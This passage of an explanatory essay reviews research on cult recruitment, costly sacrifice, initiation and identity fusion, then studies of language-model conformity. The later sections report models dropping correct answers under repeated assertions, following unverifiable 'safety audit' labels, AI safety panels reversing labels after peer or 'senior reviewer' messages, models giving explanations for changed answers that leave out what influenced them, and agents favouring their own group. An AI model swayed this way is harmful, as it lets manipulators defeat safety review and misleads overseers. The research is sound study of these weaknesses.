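The sociologist Eileen Barker tested the idea on the Unification Church in Britain and published the results in 1984 as *The Making of a Moonie*. She obtained a full list of British members so she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also lived in the group's centres for days or weeks at a time. British Religion in Numbers, a catalogue of survey data, lists samples of 224 members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend them.

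Barker's most important evidence came from following more than a thousand people who attended residential workshops in the London area in 1979. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), she reports that 90% did not join, and that most of those who did had left of their own accord within two years. According to a 1984 review of her earlier book in The Spectator, 10% of guests at the two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later. Galanter got similar results with 104 potential recruits in the United States.

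Barker concluded that people could resist the techniques and that their effects could be reversed. Her figures are strong evidence against the version of the brainwashing theory that deprogrammers promoted to parents. Most members would have left without deprogrammers kidnapping them, and Barker found that those who escaped from deprogrammers often went back more fanatical than before.

The workshops may still have had an effect. Four per cent is a small share of the guests, but it is a lot of people to take up full-time religious work after a weekend event. Some would probably have joined anyway, and estimating how many would require a comparison with similar people who never attended. The guests had also agreed to come, so they were already more interested than the average person.

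The figures also don't show whether recruits knew what they were agreeing to. Lofland and Stark observed that the early American group recruited mainly by sending members to other religious gatherings, where they posed as seekers. One future convert met Lester at such a retreat and described feeling an immediate love for him, as if for a brother. He then took her to the beach and told her that the Messiah was on earth. She was free to walk away, but she had formed her first impression of him without knowing why he was there.

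Barker's results also show that personal contact by itself has a limited effect. The Spectator's reviewer noted that hosts never left guests alone and showered them with compliments, yet nine out of ten guests still went home. A weekend of attention from friendly strangers is a much weaker tie than a long-standing friendship or months of living together.

### Joining without converting

Most of these studies count people who joined, but joining a group doesn't prove that someone has adopted its beliefs. In *The Convert as a Social Type*, Snow and Machalek (1983) use the historian A. D. Nock's term "adhesion" for taking part in a religion's rituals without taking up its way of life. People who do this treat the new worship as a useful addition to what they already have. Greil and Rudy cite research in which Hare Krishna recruits committed to taking part long before they understood or accepted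 the teachings. Active members of the UFO group also had lasting doubts about what their leaders taught.

A public declaration of faith is also weak evidence of conversion, because groups often press newcomers to make one in emotional surroundings. Snow and Machalek point out that successful preachers have known this for centuries. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, organised the people who responded to his sermons into small societies where others befriended and instructed them. His contemporary George Whitefield mostly preached and moved on, and later admitted that his followers were "a rope of sand".

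Snow and Machalek instead identify converts by four features of how they talk. Converts retell their past as a time of error. They explain almost everything by a single cause, such as karma. They reject comparisons between their faith and any other. They also treat being a convert as their main role in every situation. One tennis player, for example, said that since he had begun chanting, he felt he was playing for world peace.

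This is more precise than counting members, but a newcomer may learn a group's way of talking just to fit in. Lofland and Stark looked for deeds because words were easy to fake, but deeds can mislead too, since someone may move into the communal house mainly to be near a friend.

Converts' retelling of their past also makes much of the evidence about why people join less reliable. Converts who look back on their old lives as miserable will report tension, and those who now believe they were always searching for the truth will report seeking. Snow and Machalek think converts do this without intending to deceive. Greil and Rudy suggest trusting converts more about events, such as a move to a new city, than about how they felt at the time. By that standard, who introduced them to the group is one of the more reliable things converts can report. Notes taken as events happen are more reliable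 still, such as those of the observer who recorded Lester's doubts while he still had them.

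## Why do groups demand costly acts from members?

The total converts in Lofland and Stark's study paid their wages into a common fund, which helped the group. Other religious demands have no obvious use to anyone. Econlib's *Religious Fundamentalism and the Art of Motorcycle Club Maintenance* gives the examples of burnt offerings in Leviticus and the shaved heads of Hare Krishna devotees. Such demands may keep out people who would take more than they give, make it harder for members to leave, or change how members feel about the group. Any of these effects would produce strict groups full of devoted members, so we can't tell from the devotion alone which effect the demands have.

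### Keeping free riders out

In the summer of 1967, college students gathered in the Haight-Ashbury district of San Francisco and gave away food, clothing and medical care. *Religious Clubs* (Carvalho, 2018) reports that people with no interest in the movement's ideals came the next year for the free goods and services, and the movement collapsed. Economists call such people free riders because they enjoy what a group produces without helping to produce it.

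Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, argued that a group of perfectly rational people could benefit from seemingly pointless sacrifices because they screen out free riders, who won't make them. Screening works only if the sacrifice outweighs what a free rider would gain by joining but not what a committed member gains.

Suppose a commune gives each member meals and care worth 50 a month, along with worship and fellowship worth 90 to people who value them. A committed member does work that costs her 40, so she gains 50 + 90 − 40 = 100. A free rider skips the work and doesn't value the worship or fellowship, so he gains 50. If membership also requires a sacrifice that costs 60, she would still gain 40 but he would lose 10, so she joins and he doesn't. If the sacrifice cost 30, both would join, and if it cost 110, neither would.

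The committed member may even prefer the commune with the sacrifice. Suppose that without it, half the members are free riders, so everyone gets half as much from the group. She receives 25 and 45, and after subtracting 40 for her work, she gains only 30. A sacrifice of 60 that produces nothing raises her gain to 40, because it gets rid of the free riders. With these numbers, any sacrifice between 50 and 70 keeps free riders out and leaves her better off than she was with them. Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008) quotes Iannaccone's summary of this result: "strange as it may seem, many members come out ahead".

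Costly acts don't screen out every free rider, though. A man who loves the worship but avoids the work gains 50 + 90 = 140. This is more than the committed member gains, so any cost high enough to keep him out would drive her out first.

A group can get a member to contribute more by making life outside less rewarding, which Carvalho calls substitution. Suppose an hour at an outside job is worth 10 to a commune member, while an hour in the commune's kitchen is worth 6 to him and 8 to the other members combined. He will take the job. If a shaved head puts employers off and cuts the value of the outside hour to 5, he will cook instead. When everyone does the same, each hour produces 14 in total rather than 10. Nobody in the commune has to watch him, because outsiders' reactions are enough to keep him in the kitchen.

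Carvalho argues that religious groups often can't use fees or punishments, because they can't easily monitor who contributes and many have taboos about financial incentives. This would explain why they demand sacrifices instead of membership fees, which would at least give them money to spend.

Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory experiment. Participants divided a sum of money between a private account and a group fund, and the experimenters multiplied the contributions to the fund. Each person did best by keeping their own money and sharing in everyone else's contributions. Participants could choose which group to enter, and some chose "high sacrifice" groups, where they lost 45 cents of every dollar they kept. Carvalho reports that the experiment produced both substitution and screening, that screening was the stronger effect, and that members ended up better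 off. This is good evidence that the mechanism can work without friendship or a shared faith, but weaker evidence that religious groups rely on it, because real recruits rarely see so clearly what they would give up and gain.

Carvalho adds that a burdensome requirement may select people for reasons unrelated to how much they contribute. Suppose a small group attracts people with an unusual taste in music, and most outsiders would enjoy only its meals. Requiring members to accept a strange creed could keep those outsiders away if they found it tiresome to think about. Someone could then accept the creed mainly for the company, without believing it deeply.

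Screening people when they join can also turn away some who would have become committed later. Carvalho describes a model by Michael McBride in which people learn to value a religion by taking part in it. In this model, a group benefits from letting newcomers enjoy membership for a while before asking much of them, even though some will take advantage. This approach fits the evidence on affective bonds better than demanding a lot at entry does, because friendships take time to form.

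If strict groups leave their members better off, why do so few outsiders join them? Sosis (2003) argued in *Why aren't we all hutterites*, named after a communal Christian sect, that the rituals seem a small burden only to believers. An unbeliever who wanted the Hutterites' security would have to spend years at services that bored him. Sosis also considered why religions require prayers that nobody else sees. These can't prove anything to other members, but they may strengthen the belief that makes public rituals bearable, in which case rituals change members as well as keeping unbelievers out.

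### Did demanding communes last longer?

Nineteenth-century America had many communes, all of which needed members to work for the common good, and most of them failed. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) used records of the constraints and rituals that 83 of these communes imposed to test whether the more demanding ones survived longer. According to The Economist's account of the results, quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, a secular commune was up to four times as likely as a religious one to break up in any given year. Religious communes lasted longer the more they demanded, but secular communes did not.

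The secular result is a problem for a pure screening theory. In Iannaccone's model, the reason for a sacrifice doesn't matter, so a ban on alcohol should deter free riders from a socialist commune as well as from a Christian one. Sosis concluded that constraints also need religious belief to work. Perhaps members argued less about a rule when they thought it came from God rather than from a committee.

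The religious result has another possible explanation. A commune that survives for fifty years has more time to make rules than one that collapses after two, so survival may have produced some of the strictness.

Evidence from more recent communes also gives less support to the idea that religion itself keeps a group alive. *Where Have All the Communes Gone* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) analysed 454 modern American communes and compared those that survived after 1995 with those that did not. Religion had no significant direct effect after accounting for other differences. Communes with more members, their own land or a longer history were more likely to survive. The study tested religion rather than the costs of membership, so it doesn't show that costs are useless. But it suggests that effects attributed to religion in earlier comparisons may have been due to size and property.

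### Making it harder to leave

The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied what kept people in the same communes once they had joined. In *Commitment and Social Organization* (1968), she described three kinds of commitment. People may stay because they would lose too much by leaving, because they are attached to the other members, or because they accept the group's moral authority. Two processes strengthen each kind. Kanter renamed the last of these six processes when she expanded the work into a book in 1972, and Talking About Organizations' *Commitment and Community* gives the later list.

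| Process | What the member does | Why the member stays |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | Gives something up, such as sex or alcohol | Membership seems more valuable |
| Investment | Hands over property or years of work | Leaving means losing it |
| Renunciation | Gives up ties outside the group, or exclusive ties within it | There are fewer people to leave for |
| Communion | Shares work, meals and rituals | The other members matter more |
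| Mortification | Confesses faults or accepts public criticism | The group's judgment replaces the member's own |
| Transcendence | Submits to a leader or doctrine with special authority | Obedience seems meaningful |

The Shakers, for example, required celibacy, and members confessed their sins when they joined. The Oneida community in New York allowed sex but discouraged exclusive couples. Kanter counted this as renunciation too, because two people in love may put each other before the group. Oneida members also sat silently while others listed their faults.

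In the book, Kanter compared 9 communities that had lasted at least 25 years with 21 that had not. The lasting ones generally used more of these mechanisms. Lofland and Stark looked for recruits who already had few outside ties, but in Kanter's account, a group that practises renunciation can take someone with a close family and weaken those ties afterwards. Not every successful movement does this. Nichiren Shoshu, for example, encouraged its members to make friends outside the movement.

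Kanter's comparison has the same weakness as the later commune studies, because long-lived communities had more time to develop such practices. It also can't distinguish between practices that create commitment and practices that screen out less committed applicants. If a commune asked applicants to sign over their farms, only keen applicants would do so, and they might have stayed for decades even if they had kept their farms.

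Whether people who leave lose their property helps to distinguish screening from investment. Screening works by turning free riders away at entry, while investment discourages members from leaving for as long as they would lose their property. A commune that starts returning property to people who leave should therefore lose more of its existing members if investment was keeping them there. If the entry requirement had only selected devoted members, few existing members should leave at first, though the commune may attract less devoted applicants in future.

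Sacrifice is harder to explain this way. A man who burned his crops as an offering can't recover them by staying or by leaving, so the loss gives him no practical reason to stay. Kanter claimed that sacrifice makes membership seem more valuable to the person who made it, and psychologists tested that claim in the laboratory.

### Liking a group because joining was unpleasant

Members of clubs with harsh initiations often think highly of their clubs, perhaps because only enthusiasts were willing to go through with the initiation. To rule this out, Aronson and Mills chose at random who got the harsh initiation in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959).

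In one experiment, researchers recruited 63 college women for group discussions about the psychology of sex. The experimenter told two-thirds of them that they first had to pass an "embarrassment test". In the severe version, women read aloud 12 obscene words and two explicit passages from novels while the male experimenter supposedly watched for blushing. In the mild version, they read aloud five words such as "petting" and "virgin". The remaining women joined without a test.

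Every woman then listened over headphones to what she thought was her new group. It was a recording that Aronson and Mills had made as dull as they could. Three students talked haltingly about the secondary sexual behaviour of lower animals, contradicted themselves and left sentences unfinished. The women rated the discussion and the participants on 17 scales from 0 to 15, for a maximum of 255 points.

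Women who had taken the severe test gave ratings that totalled 195.3 on average, compared with 171.1 after the mild test and 166.7 after none. That is about 11.5 per scale after the severe test and roughly 10 in the other two groups. The mild test made no significant difference, so joining through a ritual was not enough by itself to raise ratings. Aronson and Mills also told the women that existing members had joined before the test existed, to rule out a sense of having suffered together as the cause.

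They explained the result with cognitive dissonance, a theory Leon Festinger had published two years earlier. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts conflict, and they change one to reduce the discomfort. "I humiliated myself to join this group" conflicts with "this group is boring". The humiliation was hard to deny, so the women decided the group was better than it was.

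More simply, the women may have been relieved that the embarrassment was over, or the obscene passages may have made them hope for a livelier discussion next time. Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson tried to rule these explanations out in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966) by using electric shocks instead of obscene words. Women who took stronger shocks to get into a group liked its discussion more, while those who took the same shocks for an unrelated reason did not. Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do*, repeated the original design with 70 people and gave about half of them an extra reward for completing the initiation. The effect of severity depended on whether people got the reward, which suggests that how people explain an ordeal to themselves matters as well as how bad it was.

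All of these groups existed only for an experiment. Real initiations last longer, and new members meet the people who put them through it. *Does Hazing Actually Increase Group Solidarity?* (Cimino and Thomas, 2022) followed six sets of recruits through the months-long induction of an American fraternity and found little support for the idea that harsher hazing made them feel closer to the group. The fraternity did not assign hazing at random, so the study does not cleanly refute the idea, but it does give good reason to doubt that the result of an hour-long experiment holds in a real fraternity.

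### Starting with a small request

A group can also begin with a request so easy that almost anyone will agree. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested this approach in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). In their first experiment, they phoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked a few questions about household soap. Three days later they asked each woman whether five or six men could spend two hours in her home, going through her cupboards and storage places to classify her household products. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed to the visit, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier call. Of those who had agreed to answer questions but were never asked any, 33% agreed to the visit.

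In the second experiment, someone asked residents to put up a big, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" on their front lawns. Only 17% of people with no earlier contact agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a small safe-driving sign two weeks before. Nearly half of those who had signed a petition to keep California beautiful also agreed, although the petition involved a different subject and a different kind of act. Liking for the first caller couldn't explain these results, because a different person made the large request. Freedman and Fraser suggested that the small act had changed how people saw themselves. Someone who has signed a petition may begin to think of herself as a person who helps with good causes.

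Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique, and it usually works less well than it did in Palo Alto. Arthur Beaman and colleagues (1983) reviewed fifteen years of experiments and found a small average effect. Nearly half the studies showed no effect or the opposite effect.

Groups that raise their demands gradually may be using this technique, but they may also be relying on what members have already invested. *Taking the Pledge* (1987), an observational study of Alcoholics Anonymous, describes commitment there as a funnel in which demands rise as people put more of their resources into the programme. A member who agrees to more after a year may have come to see himself as the kind of person who does such things, but he may also have a year of effort and friendships to lose. A researcher could tell these apart by testing whether he also agrees to more requests from an unrelated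 organisation. A changed self-image might make him more helpful there too, as it did with the California petition, but his investment in Alcoholics Anonymous gives him no reason to help anyone else.

### A large test of dissonance

Recent evidence has been less favorable to cognitive dissonance theory. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They used the most popular test of the theory, in which people argue for something they oppose. Most laboratories used an increase in tuition fees.

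Experimenters reminded some students that they were free to refuse and simply told others to start writing. A student who felt free couldn't blame the experimenter, so on the usual version of the theory she should feel more dissonance and come to favour higher fees more. Other students, also reminded of their freedom, suggested unrelated policies instead.

Feeling free to choose made no difference to how much students supported the policy they had argued for. On a nine-point scale, their support averaged 2.60 when the experimenters stressed their freedom and 2.66 when they did not. Both groups were more favourable than students who wrote about other policies, who averaged 2.14. The 1983 study that Vaidis and colleagues used as their model reported a very large effect of choice, but it had only ten people in each condition.

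Arguing for the policy moved students' attitudes slightly, but the reason is unclear. Students who wrote against their own views reported more discomfort and conflict than the others, as dissonance theory predicts. But among those who had felt free, the most uncomfortable students ended up less favourable to the policy, which counts against the idea that people change their minds to relieve discomfort. The students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments. If so, the result applies much better to a newcomer who has to give public testimony than to one who has to hand over a car.

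Critics of the replication pointed out that even students told to write felt fairly free to refuse, rating their freedom at 4.44 out of 9, so they may have felt dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied in *When Replication Fails* that several earlier studies had found the expected effect despite even higher ratings in the same condition. They agreed that they had not disproved dissonance theory, since they had tested only one kind of experiment.

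The replication therefore doesn't refute the initiation results, but it makes them less certain. Sleegers and colleagues list about a hundred earlier induced-compliance experiments, most with fewer than 25 people per condition. Aronson and Mills had 21 per condition. Small studies that found nothing were probably less likely to be published, so the effect of an ordeal on liking may be smaller than the published results indicate.

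### Suffering together

Some people risk their lives for a group, and a slightly stronger liking for it doesn't explain why. The psychologist William Swann and colleagues proposed identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group that makes it hard to separate one's sense of self from one's membership. To measure it, they asked people to choose from pictures of a small circle for the self and a large one for the group, with varying amounts of overlap. They classed people as fused if they chose the picture with the small circle completely inside the large one. *Dying and Killing for One's Group* (2010) found that Spaniards who felt fused with Spain were more likely to say they would jump in front of a runaway trolley to save other Spaniards.

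The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse linked fusion to ordeals. On his account, people who endure something terrifying or painful keep thinking about it, and it becomes part of how they understand themselves. When they know that others went through the same thing, they feel they share something essential with them, much as they might with a sibling. This differs from the explanation of Aronson and Mills, who deliberately removed any sense of shared suffering from their experiment. An ordeal endured alone might raise a person's opinion of a group, but on Whitehouse's account it shouldn't fuse them with its members.

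*Brothers in Arms* (Whitehouse, McQuinn and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 179 members of revolutionary battalions in Libya during the 2011 uprising. Almost all reported fusion with both their families and their battalions. When asked to choose the one group they felt most fused with, 45% of front-line fighters picked their battalion over their family, compared with 28% of those in support roles such as driving or repairs. Combat may have brought the fighters closer together, or men who already felt closest to their battalion may have volunteered for the front. The survey couldn't separate these explanations.

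Critics have questioned whether ordeals produce fusion and whether fusion alone explains extreme sacrifice. Christopher Kavanagh and colleagues (2019) surveyed 605 practitioners of Brazilian jiu-jitsu, some of whom had run a gauntlet of belt-whipping to mark a promotion. Those who had were no more fused with their club than those who had not. Fusion was associated with feeling good about the ceremony. Scott Atran and Ángel Gómez, who have interviewed fighters in Iraq, argue that people also make extreme sacrifices for sacred values, which they refuse to trade for money or safety.

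Most of the evidence on sacrifice also comes from what people say they would do, and people can say they would jump in front of a trolley without risking anything. The Libyan volunteers had taken real risks, but that survey measured whom they felt close to after they had joined. Fusion is probably a useful description of how some fighters feel about each other, but the claim that shared suffering creates it is much less certain.

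### Who pays, and what they do next

The mechanisms make different predictions about the same demand, such as a church's requirement that new members give up their savings.

| Mechanism | Who accepts the cost | What they do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | People who already value the group enough to pay | Contribute about as much as they would have if the group had waived the cost |
| Commitment through investment | People who expect membership to be worth it, including some who are wrong | Stay even if disappointed, unless they can get the investment back |
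| Change within the person | Lukewarm people too, if the demands start small or they agree before knowing how bad the act is | Like the group more, and may agree to larger requests |
| Fusion through shared ordeals | People who face hardship alongside other members | Make sacrifices for those members, even at great personal risk |

One experiment could separate several of these explanations. A church would ask every applicant to pay and, once they had agreed, surprise a random half by excusing them. Everyone would have passed the same screen, so if the payers later proved more devoted than the rest, the payment itself must have had an effect. If the payers stayed longer only while leaving meant losing their savings, investment would be the more likely reason. If they also came to think better of the church, and still did after getting the money back, paying had probably changed them.

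Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro (2010) used this design to sell a water disinfectant to families in Zambia. They offered it at one price and sometimes gave a surprise discount after a family agreed to buy. Families willing to pay more were more likely to use the disinfectant, which is a screening effect. Actually paying more had no consistent effect on use. Buying disinfectant doesn't involve friends or humiliation, so the result might be different for a church, but the study is a reason not to assume that people value something because they paid for it.

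## Do language models side with their own group?

Groups can also influence people who gave up nothing to join them. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several assistants posing as participants had all named the same wrong line. People repeated the wrong answer about 32% of the time. In *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (1990), Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues added group membership to the experiment. The assistants posed as students of either psychology, like the participants, or ancient history, according to Psychology Rocks' *Studies of conformity* (2019), a teaching summary. Conformity, meaning giving up one's own answer for the group's, was 58% with the in-group (fellow psychology students) and 8% with the out-group (ancient history students).

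### Seven peers with the same wrong answer

Language models show a similar but weaker pattern. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families. These models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. The nine tasks included a text version of Asch's line-comparison task, science questions and logic puzzles.

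Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, the researchers asked it again in a fresh conversation that listed the answers of seven other participants, who all gave the same wrong letter without reasons. The conformity rate is the share of these repeated questions on which the model switched to that letter. The researchers had written the seven answers in advance, so only one model took part in each trial.

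They then added one sentence about group membership to the model's instructions and put a label beside each participant's answer. One version put the model in Group Blue and labelled the others Blue or Green. Another labelled them as AI assistants or humans. The third labelled them as members of the model's own family, such as Llama, or as GPT models.

With no labels, the models conformed 13.3% of the time when they had to answer immediately and 6.7% when they reasoned first. The labels changed these rates as follows.

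| Label | In-group majority | Out-group majority | In-group, with reasoning | Out-group, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| Own family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% | 8.1% | 5.6% |

When the models answered immediately, discounting outsiders had a bigger effect than favouring insiders. Meaningless colour labels produced the largest discount, while human majorities had about as much influence as unlabelled ones. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may teach models to defer to people, or that models may treat unlabelled study participants as human. If the second explanation is right, the unlabelled condition is not a neutral baseline.

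Comparing the in-group and out-group columns directly is therefore safer, since both have labels. The gap is 9.1 percentage points without reasoning. Soffer and colleagues conclude that reasoning suppresses most of the group effects, because the average rates no longer differ significantly from the unlabelled rate. But their direct comparison still shows a gap of 2.4 points with reasoning, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Agents usually reason before they act, so the smaller gap probably reflects their behaviour better.

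### A correct answer from the wrong group

In Asch's experiments, having one assistant give the right answer cut conformity to the majority's wrong answer from about 32% to 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues tried the same thing with language models by making one of the seven participants answer correctly. Conformity barely changed when this ally belonged to the same group as the majority, but it rose from 16.7% to 21.4% when the majority belonged to the model's own group and the ally was an outsider.

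The reverse happened when the majority came from the out-group: an ally from the model's own group cut conformity from 7.6% to 5.2%. One possible explanation is that the group boundary is more noticeable when both labels appear in the list. A label that all seven participants share is easy to ignore, but when an out-group ally is the only one with a different label, it shows that the correct answer came from outside the model's group.

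Without reasoning, adding one human who gave the right answer raised conformity to six AI assistants' wrong answer from 17.4% to 20.0%. With reasoning, the human's answer lowered conformity slightly, from 8.1% to 6.9%. These results could matter when a person objects to something that several AI reviewers have approved.

### How the models compare with people

In people, conformity was 26 points higher with an in-group majority than in Asch's original experiments. The models' increase was 3.5 points. People were about seven times as likely to follow the in-group as the out-group, while the models were about twice as likely.

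The human results have held up reasonably well. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) found 33% conformity in Asch's task, and 25% when they paid people for correct answers. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 study of 76 students in Bosnia and Herzegovina that again found more conformity to an in-group majority.

But the comparison with models is rough. The 32% comes from Asch's participants, who were tested decades before Abrams and colleagues ran their study. People also answered aloud in front of the others, and this seems to have mattered, since Abrams and colleagues found that the in-group had less influence, and the out-group more, when people answered privately. The models' exchange ended after one answer, so the group had no chance to react. An agent that works with the same group for weeks might be under more pressure, but the experiment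 can't show how much.

### Does anyone need to be speaking?

A model that reads the same wrong answer seven times may be responding to the repeated text rather than to the participants. Hu and Qu (2026) tested this in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* by removing the participants and leaving the text.

The researchers tested six open-weight models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on seven sets of questions. Each model answered a question, read a short inserted text, and answered again. In the main conditions, the text contained six assertions of the same wrong answer. The researchers chose the wrong option to which the model had given the highest probability, and varied only who seemed to be asserting it. They then counted how often the model changed an answer that had been correct.

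| Inserted text | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, with no answer in them | 19.7% |
| "The answer is X" six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% |
| Similar statements from named people, in conversational wording | 66.8% |
| The same from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the effect remained when the text attributed the answer to no one, and attributing it to six numbered people weakened the effect on average. Paraphrasing the assertion worked as well as repeating it word for word. But when the text named an option that did not exist, the models abandoned only 15.2% of their correct answers.

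The same thing happened when the researchers hid the answer options and let two of the models reply freely. The models abandoned 75.4% of their correct answers after the repeated assertion, but they also abandoned about 49% when simply asked to double-check, so the repeated assertion added only about 26 percentage points.

Hu and Qu think the models treat the inserted text as evidence. A wrong answer attributed to a retrieved reference was about as persuasive as one attributed to the expert panel. In a separate test, two models still abandoned 52% of their answers when the text was described as an unrelated random string, compared with at least 85% for every named source.

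The "no speaker" condition may still imply a speaker, because the model receives the sentences in a message and may treat them as a correction from the user. This seems unlikely to explain the whole result, because the models also abandoned 67.7% of their correct answers when the wrong answer came from a "corrupted log".

The models' own explanations also revealed little about what had influenced them. When Hu and Qu asked models why they had changed their answers after reading assertions from numbered people, 86% of the explanations gave reasons about the question itself. An agent's explanation of why it accepted an invitation could reveal as little about the group's influence.

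### What is left for group membership?

A high conformity rate is weak evidence that models want to fit in, because repetition of the wrong answer could also produce it. Repetition may explain much of the 13.3% conformity with no labels. It can't explain the gap that Soffer and colleagues found between in-group and out-group majorities, because the repeated wrong answers were the same and only the labels differed.

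Psychology suggests three reasons the labels might matter. Psychologists usually distinguish informational influence, where people treat others' answers as evidence, from normative influence, where they go along to win approval or avoid disapproval. *Social Influence and Group Identity* (Spears, 2021) describes a third account, in which people trust their own group to be right because they see themselves as part of it. A model in a one-shot quiz has no approval to win, so its behaviour fits informational influence or group identity better than normative influence.

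Soffer and colleagues ran another experiment that helps separate trust from belonging. They labelled the participants as having or lacking a safety credential, such as a safety audit, and varied what they told the model about its own status. When they told it nothing about its status, it conformed 19.6% of the time to a majority with the credential and 6.2% of the time to a majority without it. The label had a large effect even when the model belonged to neither group.

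Models that were told they lacked the credential still followed outsiders who had it (18.9% of the time) more often than their own group (11.8%). Apparent reliability mattered more than membership, but membership also had some effect. The models followed a majority without the credential 11.8% of the time when they also lacked it, and only 2.9% of the time when they had it.

A group may therefore have more influence on an agent by claiming that its members have passed a safety audit than by calling the agent a fellow member. The credential was just a line of text, and the models had no way to check it.

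### Judging whether something is safe

An agent invited to run a script has to judge whether doing so is safe, and more is at stake in that judgment than in a quiz question. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) asked six open-weight models to label content as safe or unsafe. The content came from six datasets and included requests, conversations and descriptions of everyday actions.

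Each of the six models judged an item alone and then again after reading a message from six simulated peers. The peers either all gave the wrong label or all abstained. A panel of the six models flagged an item as unsafe if at least four of them did.

Panels like this can correct individual models' mistakes. If each of six models wrongly flags harmless content with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the panel does so with probability 15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶. That is about 7% when p = 0.3, much better than a single model's 30%, but about 97% when p = 0.875, worse than a single model's 87.5%.

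The wrong message pushed the models into this second situation. When the peers abstained, the average model wrongly flagged 56.5% of harmless items and the panel flagged 43%. When the peers called the items unsafe, the average model flagged 87.5% and the panel flagged all of them. In one example, all six models labeled as safe a question about the best way to gut a fish, then labeled it unsafe after reading the message.

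An invitation to run a dangerous script would push a model the other way, towards calling something harmful safe. Peer pressure in that direction worked much less often. When peers disagreed with a model, it switched from "safe" to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time, but from "unsafe" to "safe" only 16.8% of the time. The panel missed 6.3% of harmful items when the peers abstained and 7.7% when they gave the wrong label.

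Despite these averages, Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no resistance, switching to "safe" 95.6% of the time. The test always listed "unsafe" as option A, and models often prefer particular positions in a list, so a preference for A may explain part of the difference between the two directions.

A single authority persuaded some models more often than six peers did. When Hu and Qu told the models that a senior reviewer had examined an item carefully and was confident it was safe, Llama-3.1-8B reversed 75.8% of its correct "unsafe" judgments, compared with 18.4% for the peers. Two other models never changed their judgments in response to the senior reviewer. The senior reviewer's message also contained a longer assurance, so rank alone may not explain the difference.

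Newer models did not always do better. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini changed its judgment of harmless items from "safe" to "unsafe" in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the later GPT-5.4 mini did so in 12% to 58%. Each figure comes from about 40 items.

The peers in this study had no group label, and no condition repeated the wrong answer without attributing it to a speaker. The results are good evidence that a message shared by all the reviewers can defeat a panel, but they don't show that group loyalty contributed.

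### Sharing points with the group

In the studies above, the models only answered questions. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents would also give more to members of their own group. The main experiments covered fifteen OpenAI models, and Chen repeated six tests on three Claude models.

In the basic game, eight agents were split into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and could see a log of what it had given and received. Each agent then made separate decisions under different conditions. Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the in-group member minus those given to the out-group member, so giving eight to the in-group member and two to the other counts as six.

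Earlier studies had found that labels alone produced strong favouritism, but the agents in them couldn't keep any points for themselves. Chen found the same under that condition. Among the twelve models with a clear label effect, the effect was typically about six points, but it fell to about two when agents could keep points.

Some of this drop is arithmetic, because an agent that keeps six points has only four to give away, so its favouritism can't exceed four. But the wording also mattered. When Chen, in one test, deleted the sentence telling agents that they would receive nothing either way, the share of decisions that gave all ten points to one side fell from more than half to a quarter, even though agents still couldn't keep any points.

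Shared history affected the agents more than the group label did when giving points away left them with fewer. It added roughly 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The agents also favoured strangers who had their group's label. Again, part of the increase in favouritism arose because most models gave away more points overall when they had a history. For some weaker models, the effect also depended on the prompt's wording, and it disappeared on GPT-4.1 mini when Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose.

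Chen's best evidence comes from replacing the real history with invented histories. When agents read that each group had favoured itself, they favoured their own group. When they read that everyone had shared equally, favouritism nearly vanished. When they read that their own group had favoured the other side, agents on all fifteen models favoured the other side too. Arithmetic can't explain this reversal, and the agents were apparently copying what they had seen their group do.

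A test could easily miss a model's favouritism if the model has only seen equal sharing. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions after real games, but its agents had opened every one of those games with even splits. When Astra read an invented history in which each group favoured itself, it gave its own group 5.6 points more than the other. Claude Opus 5.5 favoured its own group by only 0.8 points in the same test.

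Individual behaviour could also outweigh group membership. Chen gave agents a history in which one member of their own group had been stingy to them and one outsider had been generous. The 11 stronger OpenAI models favoured the outsider, but the four smallest still favoured their own group.

### Changing groups

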